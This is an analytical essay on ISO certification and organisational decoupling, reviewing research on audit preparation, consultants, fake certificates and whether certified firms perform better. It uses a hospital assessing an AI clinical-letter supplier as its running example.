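In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. The first is coercion by governments and by customers on whom the organisation depends, as when a hospital requires ISO/IEC 42001 in a tender. The second is imitation when nobody is sure what works. The third comes from professionals who have taken the same courses and bring the same solutions to the organisations that hire them. A small number of consulting firms also spread the same few models among many clients. DiMaggio and Powell did not take the spread of a model as evidence that it worked.

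The hospital can therefore learn little from well-made documents. If three suppliers hired the same consultant, their written incident procedures will look alike even if their engineers handle incidents differently.

Although Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection, audits have multiplied since they wrote. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power tried to explain how this could happen without organisations necessarily becoming better run. An auditor can't watch all of an organisation's work, so she examines the system by which the organisation checks itself. To pass, the organisation needs such a system, with records that an auditor can follow. Power claims that audits make organisations auditable, which is different from making them work well. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes one of his warning signs, the creation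 of departments to manage the audit. A supplier with such a department might keep a flawless incident log in the compliance office while the engineers discuss the real incidents in a chat channel.

Audits can also change daily work for the worse. Bromley and colleagues describe employees who keep supplying the information an audit requires even when doing so is unrelated to performance or undermines it. These employees are following the policy, so their problem differs from that of the clinician who signs approvals in batches.

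### Two gaps

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the first, a gap between policy and practice, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out because it is unwilling or unable to. In the second, a gap between means and ends, the organisation carries out the policy, but doing so contributes little to the intended result.

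Suppose the supplier's charter names five members to a model review board that must approve each release. If the board never meets and the engineers release new versions whenever they think them ready, there is a gap between policy and practice.

Another version has a gap between means and ends. The board meets every second Thursday. Its members read the papers beforehand, question the engineers for two hours about training data and bias between groups of patients, and sometimes send a release back. But most of the invented medications come from abbreviations that the software misreads in scanned notes, which aren't on the board's checklist, so the letters contain as many invented medications as before.

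The diligent board counts as remediation, and the supplier is sound in the sense used in the arithmetic above. The hospital could therefore infer this correctly from the certificate and still find the wrong drugs in its letters.

Bromley and Powell argue that as organisations face more pressure to do what their policies require, the gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. They expect internal structures to become more complex, reform to become constant and resources to drift away from core goals when nobody can see whether the means serve the end. The diligent board might add two subcommittees and a new checklist every year without ever freeing an engineer for a week to work on abbreviations.

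### Why a better audit can leave the second gap open

An auditor can expose the board that never meets by asking for minutes and interviewing members separately. A longer audit or an unannounced visit would make this more reliable, but neither would reveal anything wrong with the diligent board, because its minutes are genuine and its members know their work. An auditor applying a management-system standard may therefore have no finding to report. Detecting the problem requires counting invented medications, or at least asking for evidence that the board's questions reduce them.

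Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that getting companies to comply with a standard can make the standard less effective at achieving its goals. He writes about sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, in fields where outsiders struggle to see what companies do and what effects it has. To get companies to comply, the people who run a standard need specific rules that are the same for everyone, strong incentives with real enforcement, and training in approved methods. But specific rules leave out causes that the people who wrote them didn't consider. They also suit some places better than others and discourage people from trying something better. For example, many sustainability standards ban child labour, but critics of Fairtrade reported that small farmers worried enforcing the ban could reduce family incomes and make children less likely to go to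 school.

The farmers' remarks make the risk plausible, but Wijen's paper is a theory with illustrations and doesn't estimate how common the trade-off is. The same thing could happen at the supplier. Suppose a pharmacist there reads fifty letters every Friday and tells the engineers what looks odd. The auditor wants documented reviews, so the pharmacist starts spending Fridays filling in forms for the board instead. The supplier would then comply better with the standard while its letters got worse.

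Wijen limits his claim to fields where practices and results are hard to observe. In sport, he notes, strict doping tests need not undermine fair play. He also suggests ways to ease the trade-off, one of which bears on audit preparation. The people who run a standard can use fewer detailed rules if they select applicants who share its goals and regularly train them in those goals. A consultant could provide some of that training, but coaching staff on what to tell the auditor would be unlikely to have the same effect.

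### Boiral's two field studies

For *ISO 9000* (2003), Olivier Boiral conducted almost 50 interviews with managers and employees who had to work with the quality standard. He held them outside the workplace because the commercial stakes often lead people to give an idealised view of the standard. Opinions differed sharply and were often critical. Boiral sorted the respondents into three groups: ceremonial integrators, who went along with the standard on the surface; quality enthusiasts, who spoke of it much as managers speak of their successes; and dissidents. He describes certification as a rite of passage that people in each group approached with their own strategies.

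Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict the ceremonial integrators. It fits the enthusiasts and dissidents less well, because both took the standard seriously enough to believe in it or resist it. If a company employs all three kinds of people, there may be no single answer to whether it has really adopted the standard, and an auditor's impression will depend on whom she interviews. Still, Boiral's interviews are evidence about attitudes, and a dissident may fill in the forms more accurately than an enthusiast.

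Boiral's second study, *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), covered nine Canadian organisations certified to the environmental standard. He found both ceremonial behaviour meant to display conformity and real improvements in environmental practice. This casts doubt on whether certified organisations can be sorted neatly into sound and unsound ones, as the arithmetic in the previous section did for convenience. All nine were certified, so the study can't show whether they would have improved without certification. That requires statistical comparisons with uncertified firms.

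### Which organisations decouple

Meyer and Rowan expected practices to vary behind similar structures, but their theory is less helpful for predicting which organisations will follow their own policies. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied this through 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. They found that firms under identical pressure to behave responsibly decoupled practice from policy in different ways. Some did so deliberately, where outsiders knew much less than managers did. Others did so without planning to, because different outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about what to do.

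A consultant can be useful to either kind of firm. A firm that is deliberately pretending to meet the standard will mostly want help with its evidence, while a disorganized firm may just need someone to decide who approves changes when the clinician is away, which would be remediation.

Charities show similar variety. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits around San Francisco about strategic plans, which funders often demand. Only 93 had a plan or were writing their first, so many had not adopted the practice even in form. The reasons for adopting one included outside pressure, a wish to improve and a chance encounter, and the documents that directors called strategic plans differed widely. Some organisations believed fervently in their plans, while others struggled or failed to put them into practice.

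### Whether ceremony can turn into practice

A policy adopted for show can later affect daily work if someone with authority decides to enforce it. The sociologist Tim Hallett calls it "recoupling" when a policy and daily work that had drifted apart become closely connected. His study *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) concerns an urban elementary school, the sort of organisation Meyer and Rowan had in mind. Teachers there were used to running their own classrooms until a new principal began to enforce accountability rules. This caused turmoil, as teachers lost routines they had relied on and resisted the principal. One school can't show how often recoupling happens, and here it took considerable effort and conflict.

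Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen go further in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR). They argue that it can be useful for a company to promise more than it does, because differences between its words and actions can stimulate improvement. At the supplier, an engineer who wants two days to investigate an incident could point to the procedure that management signed.

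*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three authors, is more cautious. It draws on the philosopher John Austin, who distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as making a promise, from the effect on those who hear it. A company makes a promise by publishing a policy, but what follows depends on many other people over a long time, and the company can't plan all of it. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes one way this can go wrong. Employees start to scrutinise management's aspirational talk, and if management only repeats it, the tension leads them to disengage.

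These papers on aspirational talk are conceptual, so they show that talk can lead to action but not how often it does. Wijen cites a more direct observation, from Boxenbaum and Jonsson's research review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, that decoupling became infrequent where training programmes had already made an ethics code part of daily activities.

Even if aspirations often come true, that justifies policies better than it justifies certificates. A supplier's AI policy can reasonably describe what it is trying to become, but a hospital that relies on a certificate in March gains nothing yet from engineers who will start following the procedure in November. If suppliers usually come to follow procedures they first adopted for show, a supplier on its third certificate should be a safer choice than one on its first, although its staff may simply have become good at audits.

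### What would tell ceremony from substance

To see whether a policy has become practice, one could look at what people do when it gets in the way of their other goals and no audit is near. One could check whether the review board has ever held up a release that the sales team wanted, and whether incident reports are spread over the year or bunched before the auditor's visit. These signs can mislead. A board that never refuses anything could be working well, because engineers who know it is strict may fix faults before the meeting. The evidence would then be in the changes they made in the days before it. A supplier that knew buyers were asking about delayed releases could also arrange one.

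Researchers can also compare two accounts that an organisation gives for different purposes. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofit organisations' survey answers with five million words from their websites. Professionalism and evaluation kept organisations from embellishing, but mismatches remained frequent. Ratings led organisations to play down management practices that they actually had, so public statements can understate practice as well as exaggerate it.

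None of this would reveal the problem with the diligent board. That requires comparing the number of invented medications per thousand letters before and after the board started work, preferably alongside the figures for a similar supplier without a board. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for the same shift in research on corporate responsibility, from whether companies carry out their activities to what those activities do for the environment and society. The hospital can start by asking the supplier how many medications its software invented last month, because a supplier that doesn't know this can't know whether its board is doing any good.

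## How organisations prepare for and pass ISO audits

To find out what a supplier does when no auditor is around, the hospital would have to ask the supplier's employees, who have little reason to tell a customer. They may be more open with a researcher. For *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), Olivier Boiral interviewed 60 people, each from a different Quebec organisation certified under ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001.

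### Cramming for the audit

Respondents described staff preparing like students before an exam, catching up on paperwork at the last minute and memorising answers to likely questions. The auditors then came for two or three days. No respondent said the audit had gone badly, and more than a third linked their success to knowing its date and conditions in advance.

Boiral calls the attitude behind this the "degree-purchasing syndrome", a term borrowed from education. Some companies want the certificate and see the management system only as a requirement for getting it, much as some students see themselves as customers buying a qualification.

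Memorising answers is rehearsal, at least when the answers describe something the staff don't do. Last-minute paperwork is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier's engineers dealt with eleven invented medications during the year but wrote up only two, then filled in the other nine forms from memory in the week before the audit. If they put that week's date on the forms, an alert auditor can ask why they filed nine in four days. If they backdate the forms, they have fabricated evidence, even though all nine incidents happened. The auditor is checking whether the team records incidents as they occur, and would wrongly conclude from the backdated forms that it does.

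However, deception was rare in Boiral's interviews. Preparation could also mobilise staff, which makes sense because an audit gives quality managers a deadline for getting colleagues to act. Some of the work done before the audit may last. Many respondents also valued their auditors as advisers. *The effects of external auditors and certification bodies* (Prajogo, Nair and Castka) provides some support for this. Among 537 certified firms in Australia and New Zealand, better external auditors were associated with better operational results.

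Boiral's sample limits what one can infer from the interviews. Every organisation in it had a certificate, so the fact that nobody reported a bad audit is weak evidence of how hard audits are to fail. Only one person spoke for each organisation, although Boiral's earlier interviews had found that people working under the standard disagreed sharply about it. A quality manager who knows which employees memorised what may still not know whether the night shift follows the procedure. The interviews are good evidence that companies cram for audits and of how they do it, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how many of the certificates in its files were obtained this way.

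### What consultants do

UNIDO's *ISO 9001* (2012) contains an unusually detailed breakdown of the help that companies buy. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization produced it with ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which gave way to Global ACI at the start of 2026. The survey covered 604 certified firms in 12 Asian countries. Of these, 81% had used a consultant, according to 9001 Council's *Should You Use an ISO 9001 Consultant?* (2020), an editorial that collects surveys of small firms. The firms that had used one described the consultant's part in each task:

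| Task | Consultant did it | Consultant gave input | Consultant not involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training internal auditors | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Awareness training for employees | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Writing the quality manual | 22% | 70% | 8% |
| Carrying out internal audits | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Writing work instructions | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Choosing the certification body | 10% | 30% | 60% |
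| Negotiating with the certification body | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| Doing the management review | 6% | 39% | 55% |

Training was the work consultants most often took over completely, and it could easily be remediation. Most firms wrote their own manual, with contributions from the consultant. UNIDO was more worried about the 30 firms that said their consultant had reviewed the system for them, because ISO 9001 requires top management to do that review.

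Nearly all firms with 25 employees or fewer had used a consultant, compared with about 60% of those with more than 875. UNIDO suggests that large firms have their own staff to do the work and may already have some kind of management system. A small firm can buy a template kit instead of hiring a consultant, but 9001 Council notes that sellers seldom offer these kits in languages other than English.

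Companies also got certified faster. Among firms that had held a certificate for more than ten years, 26% had obtained it within six months of deciding to seek it, compared with 51% of firms certified within the last three years. Of the more recent group, 15% had taken three months or less. UNIDO attributes the hurry to customers increasingly demanding a certificate before buying, and reports that unrealistically quick implementation led to weaker systems. Haste also limits what an auditor can check, because a supplier that started in January and faces its main audit in March can't have a year's worth of incident reports.

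One might guess that consultants were behind the faster certification, but UNIDO found no link between using a consultant and getting certified sooner.

### Whether the consultant makes a difference

Marimon Viadiu and Cristóbal Fransi (2005), in *A study of the ISO 9000 certification process*, looked at Catalan companies that obtained certificates between 1997 and 1999 with a consultant's help. They identified three types of company behaviour. The companies that gained most saw certification as one more step towards total quality management, an approach in which the whole company keeps working on quality. Companies that were sceptical about ISO 9000 were more likely to think poorly of the consultant's work.

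When a committed client has a good consultant, the commitment may well have come first rather than resulted from the consultant's work. A company that wants to improve will probably give its consultant time and access to staff, and then act on the advice, while one that resents the process may give the same consultant little time or access and later complain about the result.

In another Spanish study, *La consultoría en España*, Marimon Viadiu, Casadesús and Heras (2006) looked more directly at whether consultants change how their clients work. They examined how well consultants got clients to adopt the eight principles behind the standard, such as focusing on customers and basing decisions on facts. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, consultants made it neither easier nor harder for clients to take up the spirit of the standard, and the consultant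 "provides little value when it comes to actually implementing the norm".

Consultants did get clients to adopt continuous improvement, but they were worst at conveying the principle of managing a company's processes as one connected system. If the hospital's supplier had this weakness, its engineers might fill in incident forms properly, but the forms would never reach the people who decide what to fix in the next version.

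Marimon Viadiu and colleagues found that consultants who best conveyed the principles brought their clients the most benefit and got more recommendations. A consultant who helps clients fix problems may therefore earn more in the long run than one who only gets them through the audit. But if the same clients judged both the consultant and the benefits, some may have liked their consultant and rated everything generously.

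Most of the other evidence is about satisfaction. In the Asian survey, 97% of clients were satisfied or very satisfied with their consultant, but they all had their certificates, so the survey left out any firm whose consultant had failed to get it certified. 9001 Council surveyed only 39 small and medium-sized American firms, but asked them about the time after the consultant left as well as before. "Hands-on" consultants, who wrote most of the documents and ran the project, were popular until they left. Managers then struggled without them, and some called their new system unworkable. The head of a small IT firm in Massachusetts said the consultant had got the firm through the process but left it a manual that was too hard to follow. "Hands-off" consultants mostly guided the staff, who disliked the extra work at first but later thought better of the consultants. An earlier survey of 305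 firms in Galicia and northern Portugal also found that clients of hands-off consultants were the most satisfied with the resulting system.

This suggests that a firm gets less lasting change when a consultant does the work for it. But firms choose their consultants, and a firm whose staff are willing to write their own procedures is more likely to choose a hands-off consultant.

None of these studies compares how similar firms work with and without a consultant. The closest is a 1997 survey of 160 certified companies in Western Australia, as described by 9001 Council. The companies relied mainly on staff training or on a consultant. They said training had improved their culture, but their views of consultants were mixed, with complaints about excessive paperwork. Because the companies chose their own approach, existing differences between them could explain these results.

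Comparing firms that hire consultants with firms that don't, without adjusting for size, could make consultants look responsible for problems caused by a shortage of staff. Small firms hire consultants more often, and when UNIDO sent people to inspect certified firms, the small ones also had weaker systems. A convincing study would offer free consultancy to a randomly chosen half of a few hundred first-time applicants and examine everyone's working records a year later. Without a study like this, nobody can say with much confidence whether consultants mostly help firms fix their systems or rehearse for the audit.

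### How auditors explain their independence

An auditor who suspects rehearsal must still be willing to tell the client, who pays for the audit. Dogui (2013) asked 36 Canadian professionals about this for a doctoral thesis at Laval University, *Indépendance des auditeurs et enjeux éthiques de la certification*. The group included ISO 14001 auditors, managers of certification bodies, accreditation inspectors, consultants and corporate environmental managers.

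Most of them defended the present payment system on the principle that whoever uses a service should pay for it. They argued that the money does not sway auditors, because auditors have a contractual duty and a code of ethics, somebody else at the certification body negotiates the price, and the client owes the fee whether or not it receives a certificate.

These safeguards are real, and the last one matters because a fee that depended on passing would be much worse. But a client that fails can still take its business elsewhere. Dogui also found that auditors often adapt their behaviour to a client's size and economic situation. Some of that is sensible, because a workshop with nine employees doesn't need as much paperwork as a refinery. Overlooking a fault because the client was short of money would be harder to defend.

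The interviewees also used stereotypes and stories to support their belief in auditors' independence, and Dogui notes how little they questioned it. Many of their arguments rely on the existence of a procedure. An auditor who accepts a code of ethics as proof of his own independence may readily accept a written incident procedure as proof that the supplier's engineers report incidents.

Canada had no formal rule on how long an auditor could stay with a client, so this depended largely on what the client wanted, and auditors often stayed for several certification cycles. An auditor who has visited a plant for six years knows where to look and may notice that this year's incident reports read like last year's, but may also have grown fond of the people and used to their way of doing things. Dogui suggests changing the auditor after six years, which is two full cycles.

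Dogui concludes that auditors interpret ISO 14001 rather flexibly and concentrate more on procedures than on substance, which would help explain how companies that adopt the standard superficially still get certified. Dogui inferred this from interviews with professionals. People tend to present their own occupation favourably, so the admissions of lax practice are more credible, but the interviews contain no count of audits in which an auditor let something pass.

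### Certificates without a real audit

A company can also skip most of the preparation and commit fraud. For *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019), Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral interviewed 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. The interviewees described several quite different things that people call fake certificates.

The crudest fake is a real certificate with the company's name changed. The next crudest are certificates from "certification mills", which have no accreditation or invent their own accreditation body. One interviewee described the typical owner of a mill as a man with a printer. A few interviewees said these certificates were not necessarily fake, because ISO does not require certification bodies to be accredited.

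Other certificates come from properly accredited bodies. Some companies get one by submitting basic paperwork, often a generic quality system copied from elsewhere. Others have a consultant build a fuller system that nobody uses, then invent records for each later audit.

About 70% of the interviewees thought forgeries were not the main problem, because a genuine certificate was so easy to get. One said somebody had offered him a certificate for the equivalent of 6,000 euros. Close to 90% described audits in China as lax. About 70% said certification bodies might carry out surveillance or renewal audits without visiting the company. Some said the same firm would set up a client's system and then audit it, which ISO's impartiality rule forbids.

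These interviews concern fraud and offer little evidence about honest companies that hire a coach, but they do show what can happen once buyers stop trusting a certificate. Several managers said that a supplier's certificate meant nothing to them. They sent their own people to audit every supplier equally thoroughly, certified or not. With these buyers, even a sound Chinese supplier gets no credit for the certificate it paid for.

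Nobody knows how common the fakes were. One interviewee said that 50% of the certificates he met in his work were fake, and another said that 75% of China's certificates broke the international rules for accredited certification. These are two people's impressions of different things. The researchers also found some interviewees through others, which can easily produce a group with the same suspicions. In a 2015 UNIDO survey, by contrast, 75% of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral attribute this to respondents giving the expected answer, particularly as China's accreditation body had promoted the survey. Neither the interviews nor the survey involved checking a random sample of certificates.

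The problem also occurs outside China, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral cite cases from the United States, Kenya, Spain, Sweden and elsewhere. Some of it may have become easier to catch since. Their interviewees complained that there was no central register of certificates, and CertSearch now provides one, though it has gaps. Checking the register can expose a forged certificate or a certificate mill, but if an accredited body issued a certificate for copied paperwork, the register will list it like any other.

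### Where unchanged practice gets through

UNIDO made a rare attempt to see what certified firms were like between audits. It trained 28 quality professionals and sent them on one-day visits to more than 500 firms, 92% of which they judged acceptable or better. IAF's *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (2017) presents the project's results as good news for firms, customers and whole economies.

That figure is evidence against the idea that most certificates are just for show, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 46% of the firms the project approached agreed to a visit. Several certification bodies refused to share their client lists, which UNIDO believes made the results look better. The visitors also gave a middling "OK" whenever they saw no reason for doubt, and 43% of firms got that mark. They found clear evidence that 49% of firms met the intent of the standard.

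In the detailed scores, visitors gave only 6% of firms low marks for the quality manual, which was supposed to reflect how the firm worked. They gave 20% low marks for preventing faults, and 17% low marks for finding the causes of faults and correcting them. If these scores are right, more of these firms resembled the diligent review board that never deals with the abbreviations than the board that never meets.

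Customers had separately named 33 of the visited suppliers as good and 8 as bad, and the good ones scored consistently better in the one-day visits. Eight is a small sample, but the result suggests that auditors, who usually have longer than a day, could tell many strong firms from weak ones if they looked at the right things.

The most obvious weak point is the fixed audit date, which lets a company put off a year's paperwork and do it in one week. The internal audit is another, because the consultant who wrote the manual may also carry it out. The external auditor then receives records of a consultant checking his own work.

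The main audit depends heavily on what the auditor asks to see. Half of the firms in the Asian survey agreed that auditors spent most of their time on procedures and records, which are the easiest evidence to produce at the last minute. Most said that auditors were keen to watch and talk to the people doing the work, and that the consultant had not answered most of the questions. An auditor who watches an engineer handle a real incident is much harder to fool with a memorised answer, although firms can still stage what the auditor sees.

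More time would help, but certification bodies mostly followed IAF's guidance on how long audits should last, so any objection to two or three days is an objection to the guidance. UNIDO found that audits of firms with fewer than 25 employees lasted longer than the guidance recommended, and audits of larger firms generally stayed within the reductions it allowed.

The surveillance audit should be the hardest to prepare for at the last minute. By then the certificate is a year old, and a company that follows its procedures should have twelve months of ordinary records, with the gaps and odd entries that real work leaves. But surveillance audits are short and often cover only some of the controls, so a supplier that stopped reporting incidents the week after its first audit has a fair chance of not being asked about them.

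## Whether certified organisations perform better

Interviews can't show whether a supplier that stops reporting incidents after its audit is typical of certified companies or a rare exception. Another approach is to look at how certified organisations perform, regardless of how they got their certificates. Researchers have done this mostly for manufacturers, because governments collect figures on factories' pollution, violations and sales.

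Certified organisations could perform better for two reasons. Better organisations may be more likely to apply (selection), or certification may improve the organisations that go through it (a treatment effect).

A hospital choosing among three suppliers can benefit from either a selection effect or a treatment effect. If certified suppliers invent four medications per thousand letters and uncertified ones invent six, the hospital should prefer a certified supplier, whatever causes the gap. But if the hospital already has an uncertified supplier under contract until 2029, making that supplier get certified will help only if there is a treatment effect. If the certified suppliers already had a rate of four when they applied, the hospital's supplier will pay for a certificate and still invent six medications per thousand letters.

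Selection can also have the opposite effect, because badly run organisations may need a certificate most. Certification could then improve every organisation that gets it without making certified organisations better, on average, than uncertified ones.

### Quality certificates and business results

Most large studies of ISO 9001 and its predecessors measure business success, for which data are easy to get. Terlaak and King (2006) followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years and found that they grew faster after certification. The growth was greater where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, and improvements in the plants' operations did not explain it. This suggests that buyers treated the certificate as a signal, but it doesn't show that they were right to. A plant may also seek certification because a large new customer has asked for it. Such a plant would have grown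 without the certificate if the customer had not wanted one.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* tracks the profits and other financial results, from 1987 to 1997, of every publicly traded American manufacturer with an ISO 9000 certificate. The researchers compared these firms with several control groups, matched on size, past performance or both. Certified firms did better than the controls after their first certificate. The size and timing of the gain depended on the control group, but after three years the gain was highly statistically significant with every group. Matching on past results can't rule out that the certified firms had recently hired better managers, who both improved profits and wanted a certificate.

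Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at adopters. The survival result is the hardest to interpret, because a company that expects to close within a year has little reason to adopt the standard. Matching by industry and size would not account for a company's lack of orders.

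The hospital could still use this evidence to choose a supplier that is likely to exist in five years. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether certification helps suppliers survive or healthy suppliers are more likely to get certified. But none of these outcomes is a good measure of the number of invented medications. Sales, for example, can rise because a certificate wins customers, even if the product hasn't changed.

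### Certified plants that polluted more

Environmental certificates are easier to study because factories in many countries must report what they emit. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) studied 7,899 American manufacturing facilities between 1995 and 2001. About 7% of them eventually got an ISO 14001 certificate. The researchers added up each plant's toxic waste, weighted by how poisonous it was, and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size in that industry.

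Spence's signalling theory predicts that cleaner plants will certify because certification costs them less. King and colleagues found instead that certified plants performed about 0.18 standard deviations worse than their peers.

They also checked whether certified plants had a working environmental management system. They inferred this from the plants' reports to the government, which listed changes made to reduce waste and where the ideas had come from. They counted a plant as having a system if an idea came from a source such as an internal audit or a formal scheme for employees' suggestions. Their estimates imply that roughly 60% of certified plants had one, compared with 48% of the others. The true figures are probably higher for both groups, because they would not have counted a plant that had a good system but made no changes that year.

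Having a system was followed by better performance the next year, by about 0.08 standard deviations. The estimate for certification was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03. This was not significant at the 1% level, which King and colleagues used because their sample was so large, but it would have been borderline at the more usual 5% level. They warn against treating the result as evidence of no effect, since few plants had been certified for long. They also estimated the effects of the system and the certificate together, so if a plant built its system in order to get certified, some of the benefit of certification would be attributed to the system.

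King and colleagues conclude that the more a standard helps firms improve, the worse it may be at distinguishing strong performers from weak ones. Certification works as a signal only if weak performers don't find it worth getting, but they often have the most to gain from adopting a standard's useful practices. Fixing problems before an audit raises the same difficulty, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

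### Certified plants that broke the law less

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, viewed ISO 14001 more favourably, based on records of many of the same kinds of factories. They studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under clean air law, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that the government listed each facility as out of compliance.

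Potoski and Prakash found little raw difference between certified facilities, which were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, and uncertified ones, at 12.5%. It is unclear which group did better, because the paper also gives an average of 11.4% for the whole sample, which fits better if the two figures are swapped. After adjusting for other differences between the facilities, they estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

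The adjustment first estimates how likely each facility was to get certified, given its past compliance, emissions, size, inspections and surroundings. Facilities that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to certify than those with perfect or very poor records. The second step estimates the effect of certification on later compliance, allowing for unobserved factors that may have influenced both certification and compliance. The result implies that without certification, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about a fifth of the time.

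Potoski and Prakash separate the two effects in their main model by assuming that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making certification more or less likely. They defend this by arguing that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than amounts of pollution. The assumption is still strong, because a plant that emits more may have more equipment to maintain and more records to get wrong. They report similar results from several other models, including simpler ones without the two-step correction, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. Timing is another problem, because a facility certified in late 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, although most of those months came before the certificate.

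If the estimate is right, certification prevents four weeks of violations a year at each certified plant, and a regulator could reasonably encourage it for that reason. But a customer comparing certified and uncertified plants wouldn't see this effect. The two groups would comply with the law about equally, because the plants that certified would otherwise have been worse.

The two American studies conflict less than they seem to. A management system that reminds people to file reports and service filters could improve legal compliance without reducing total waste much. A plant can also be dirtier than its peers but improving faster. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion analysis of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues considered such results consistent with their own because other researchers had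 not separated the decision to build a management system from the decision to certify it.

### A benefit that lasted a year

Barla's *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* covers fewer plants but uses much more detailed data, with monthly figures from 37 plants between 1997 and 2003. Certification did not reduce the suspended solids the plants discharged or the volume of waste water. It seemed to reduce biological oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays in a river. That improvement appeared in the first year after certification and did not seem to last.

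The improvement Barla found may have faded because people took extra care around the audit and then relaxed. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the sample was 37 and only one of three measures changed. Barla's result resembles that of the hospital accreditation study, in which compliance dropped after the inspectors left, but does not establish the cause.

Studies like this may also miss benefits they don't measure. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* points out that most earlier research considered only one kind of pollution, or only legal compliance, and might underestimate what management systems achieve. A paper mill could save a great deal of energy while discharging the same amount of solids, and a study that measured only the solids would find no improvement.

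The results probably also depend on how much a plant polluted before certification. According to Nemati (2019), earlier studies had not distinguished between facilities by how much they polluted. The effect could be weak among heavy polluters, which might seek certification to calm the public and get fewer inspections, and among clean plants, which may have little left to improve. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014), Potoski and Prakash found that the effect of ISO 14001 also depends on how strict a country's own environmental rules are. This makes it risky to apply a result from American factories to, say, software suppliers in a country that has barely begun to regulate AI.

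### Separating careful holders from careless ones

All of these comparisons treat certified organisations as one group. Aravind and Christmann (2011) divided certified facilities by how well they had implemented ISO 14001. As a whole, certified facilities did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance. But facilities with high-quality implementation performed better than uncertified facilities, while those with low-quality implementation did not differ significantly from them.

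This could explain much of the disagreement among the other studies. Suppose a third of certified plants pollute 15% less than their peers and the rest pollute the same amount as before. The average certified plant then pollutes 5% less, which is easy to miss because pollution varies so much between plants. Since the effect of ISO 14001 depends on who is using it, a study with more careful plants in its sample would show a clear benefit, and one with fewer would show none.

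Ferrón-Vílchez (2016) describes the low-quality implementers as those that had not invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their systems. The distinction therefore concerns upkeep as well as what was in place on the day of the audit. One plant might have rehearsed for the audit, obtained the certificate and never changed anything. Another might have made real changes in the first year, then lost its environmental manager and stopped maintaining its system. Both would count as low-quality implementers but hold the same certificate as a plant that maintained its system carefully.

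If the split is real, an outsider such as a hospital might learn more by asking a supplier how many hours it has spent on its management system since the last audit than by looking at its certificate. The supplier could exaggerate the hours, and would soon learn to if every hospital asked.

A finding of no significant difference doesn't prove that the careless plants were the same as uncertified ones; they may have been slightly better or worse. Also, nobody assigned plants to implement the standard well or badly. A plant with good engineers and a conscientious manager would probably implement ISO 14001 carefully and have been cleaner than others even without it. Finding out what the certificate adds would require comparing careful certified plants with careful uncertified ones.

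Ferrón-Vílchez (2016), in *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance*, came close to this with a survey from 2003 of 1,214 manufacturers in seven countries, each with a single production site. Managers said which of five things they regularly monitored: use of natural resources, solid waste, waste water, local air pollution and global pollutants such as greenhouse gases. Ferrón-Vílchez counted firms as careful if they monitored at least three, then compared four groups:

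| Group | Certified | Monitors at least three things | Reported reductions, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | No | No | (baseline) |
| Symbolic | Yes | No | No significant difference on any of five measures |
| Invisible | No | Yes | More likely on all five |
| Factual | Yes | Yes | More likely on all five |

Careful uncertified firms were more likely to report cutting their environmental impacts than firms that monitored little. Careful firms with a certificate did better still on four of the five measures, all except local air pollution. A certificate seems to go with better results mainly in firms that are already careful, although these findings can't show that the certificate caused the difference.

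For local air pollution, the symbolic firms' estimated advantage over the passive firms was 0.535, slightly higher than the careful certified firms' 0.520, but only the latter estimate was statistically significant. The estimate for the symbolic firms was much less precise, perhaps because there were few of them. They showed no sign of an advantage on resource use or one other measure.

A bigger concern is that the same managers reported both the monitoring and the results. A manager who doesn't measure waste water can't know whether it has gone down, and may well tick "no change". Some of the apparent benefit of careful monitoring could therefore arise because managers who measure are more likely to notice and report a reduction.

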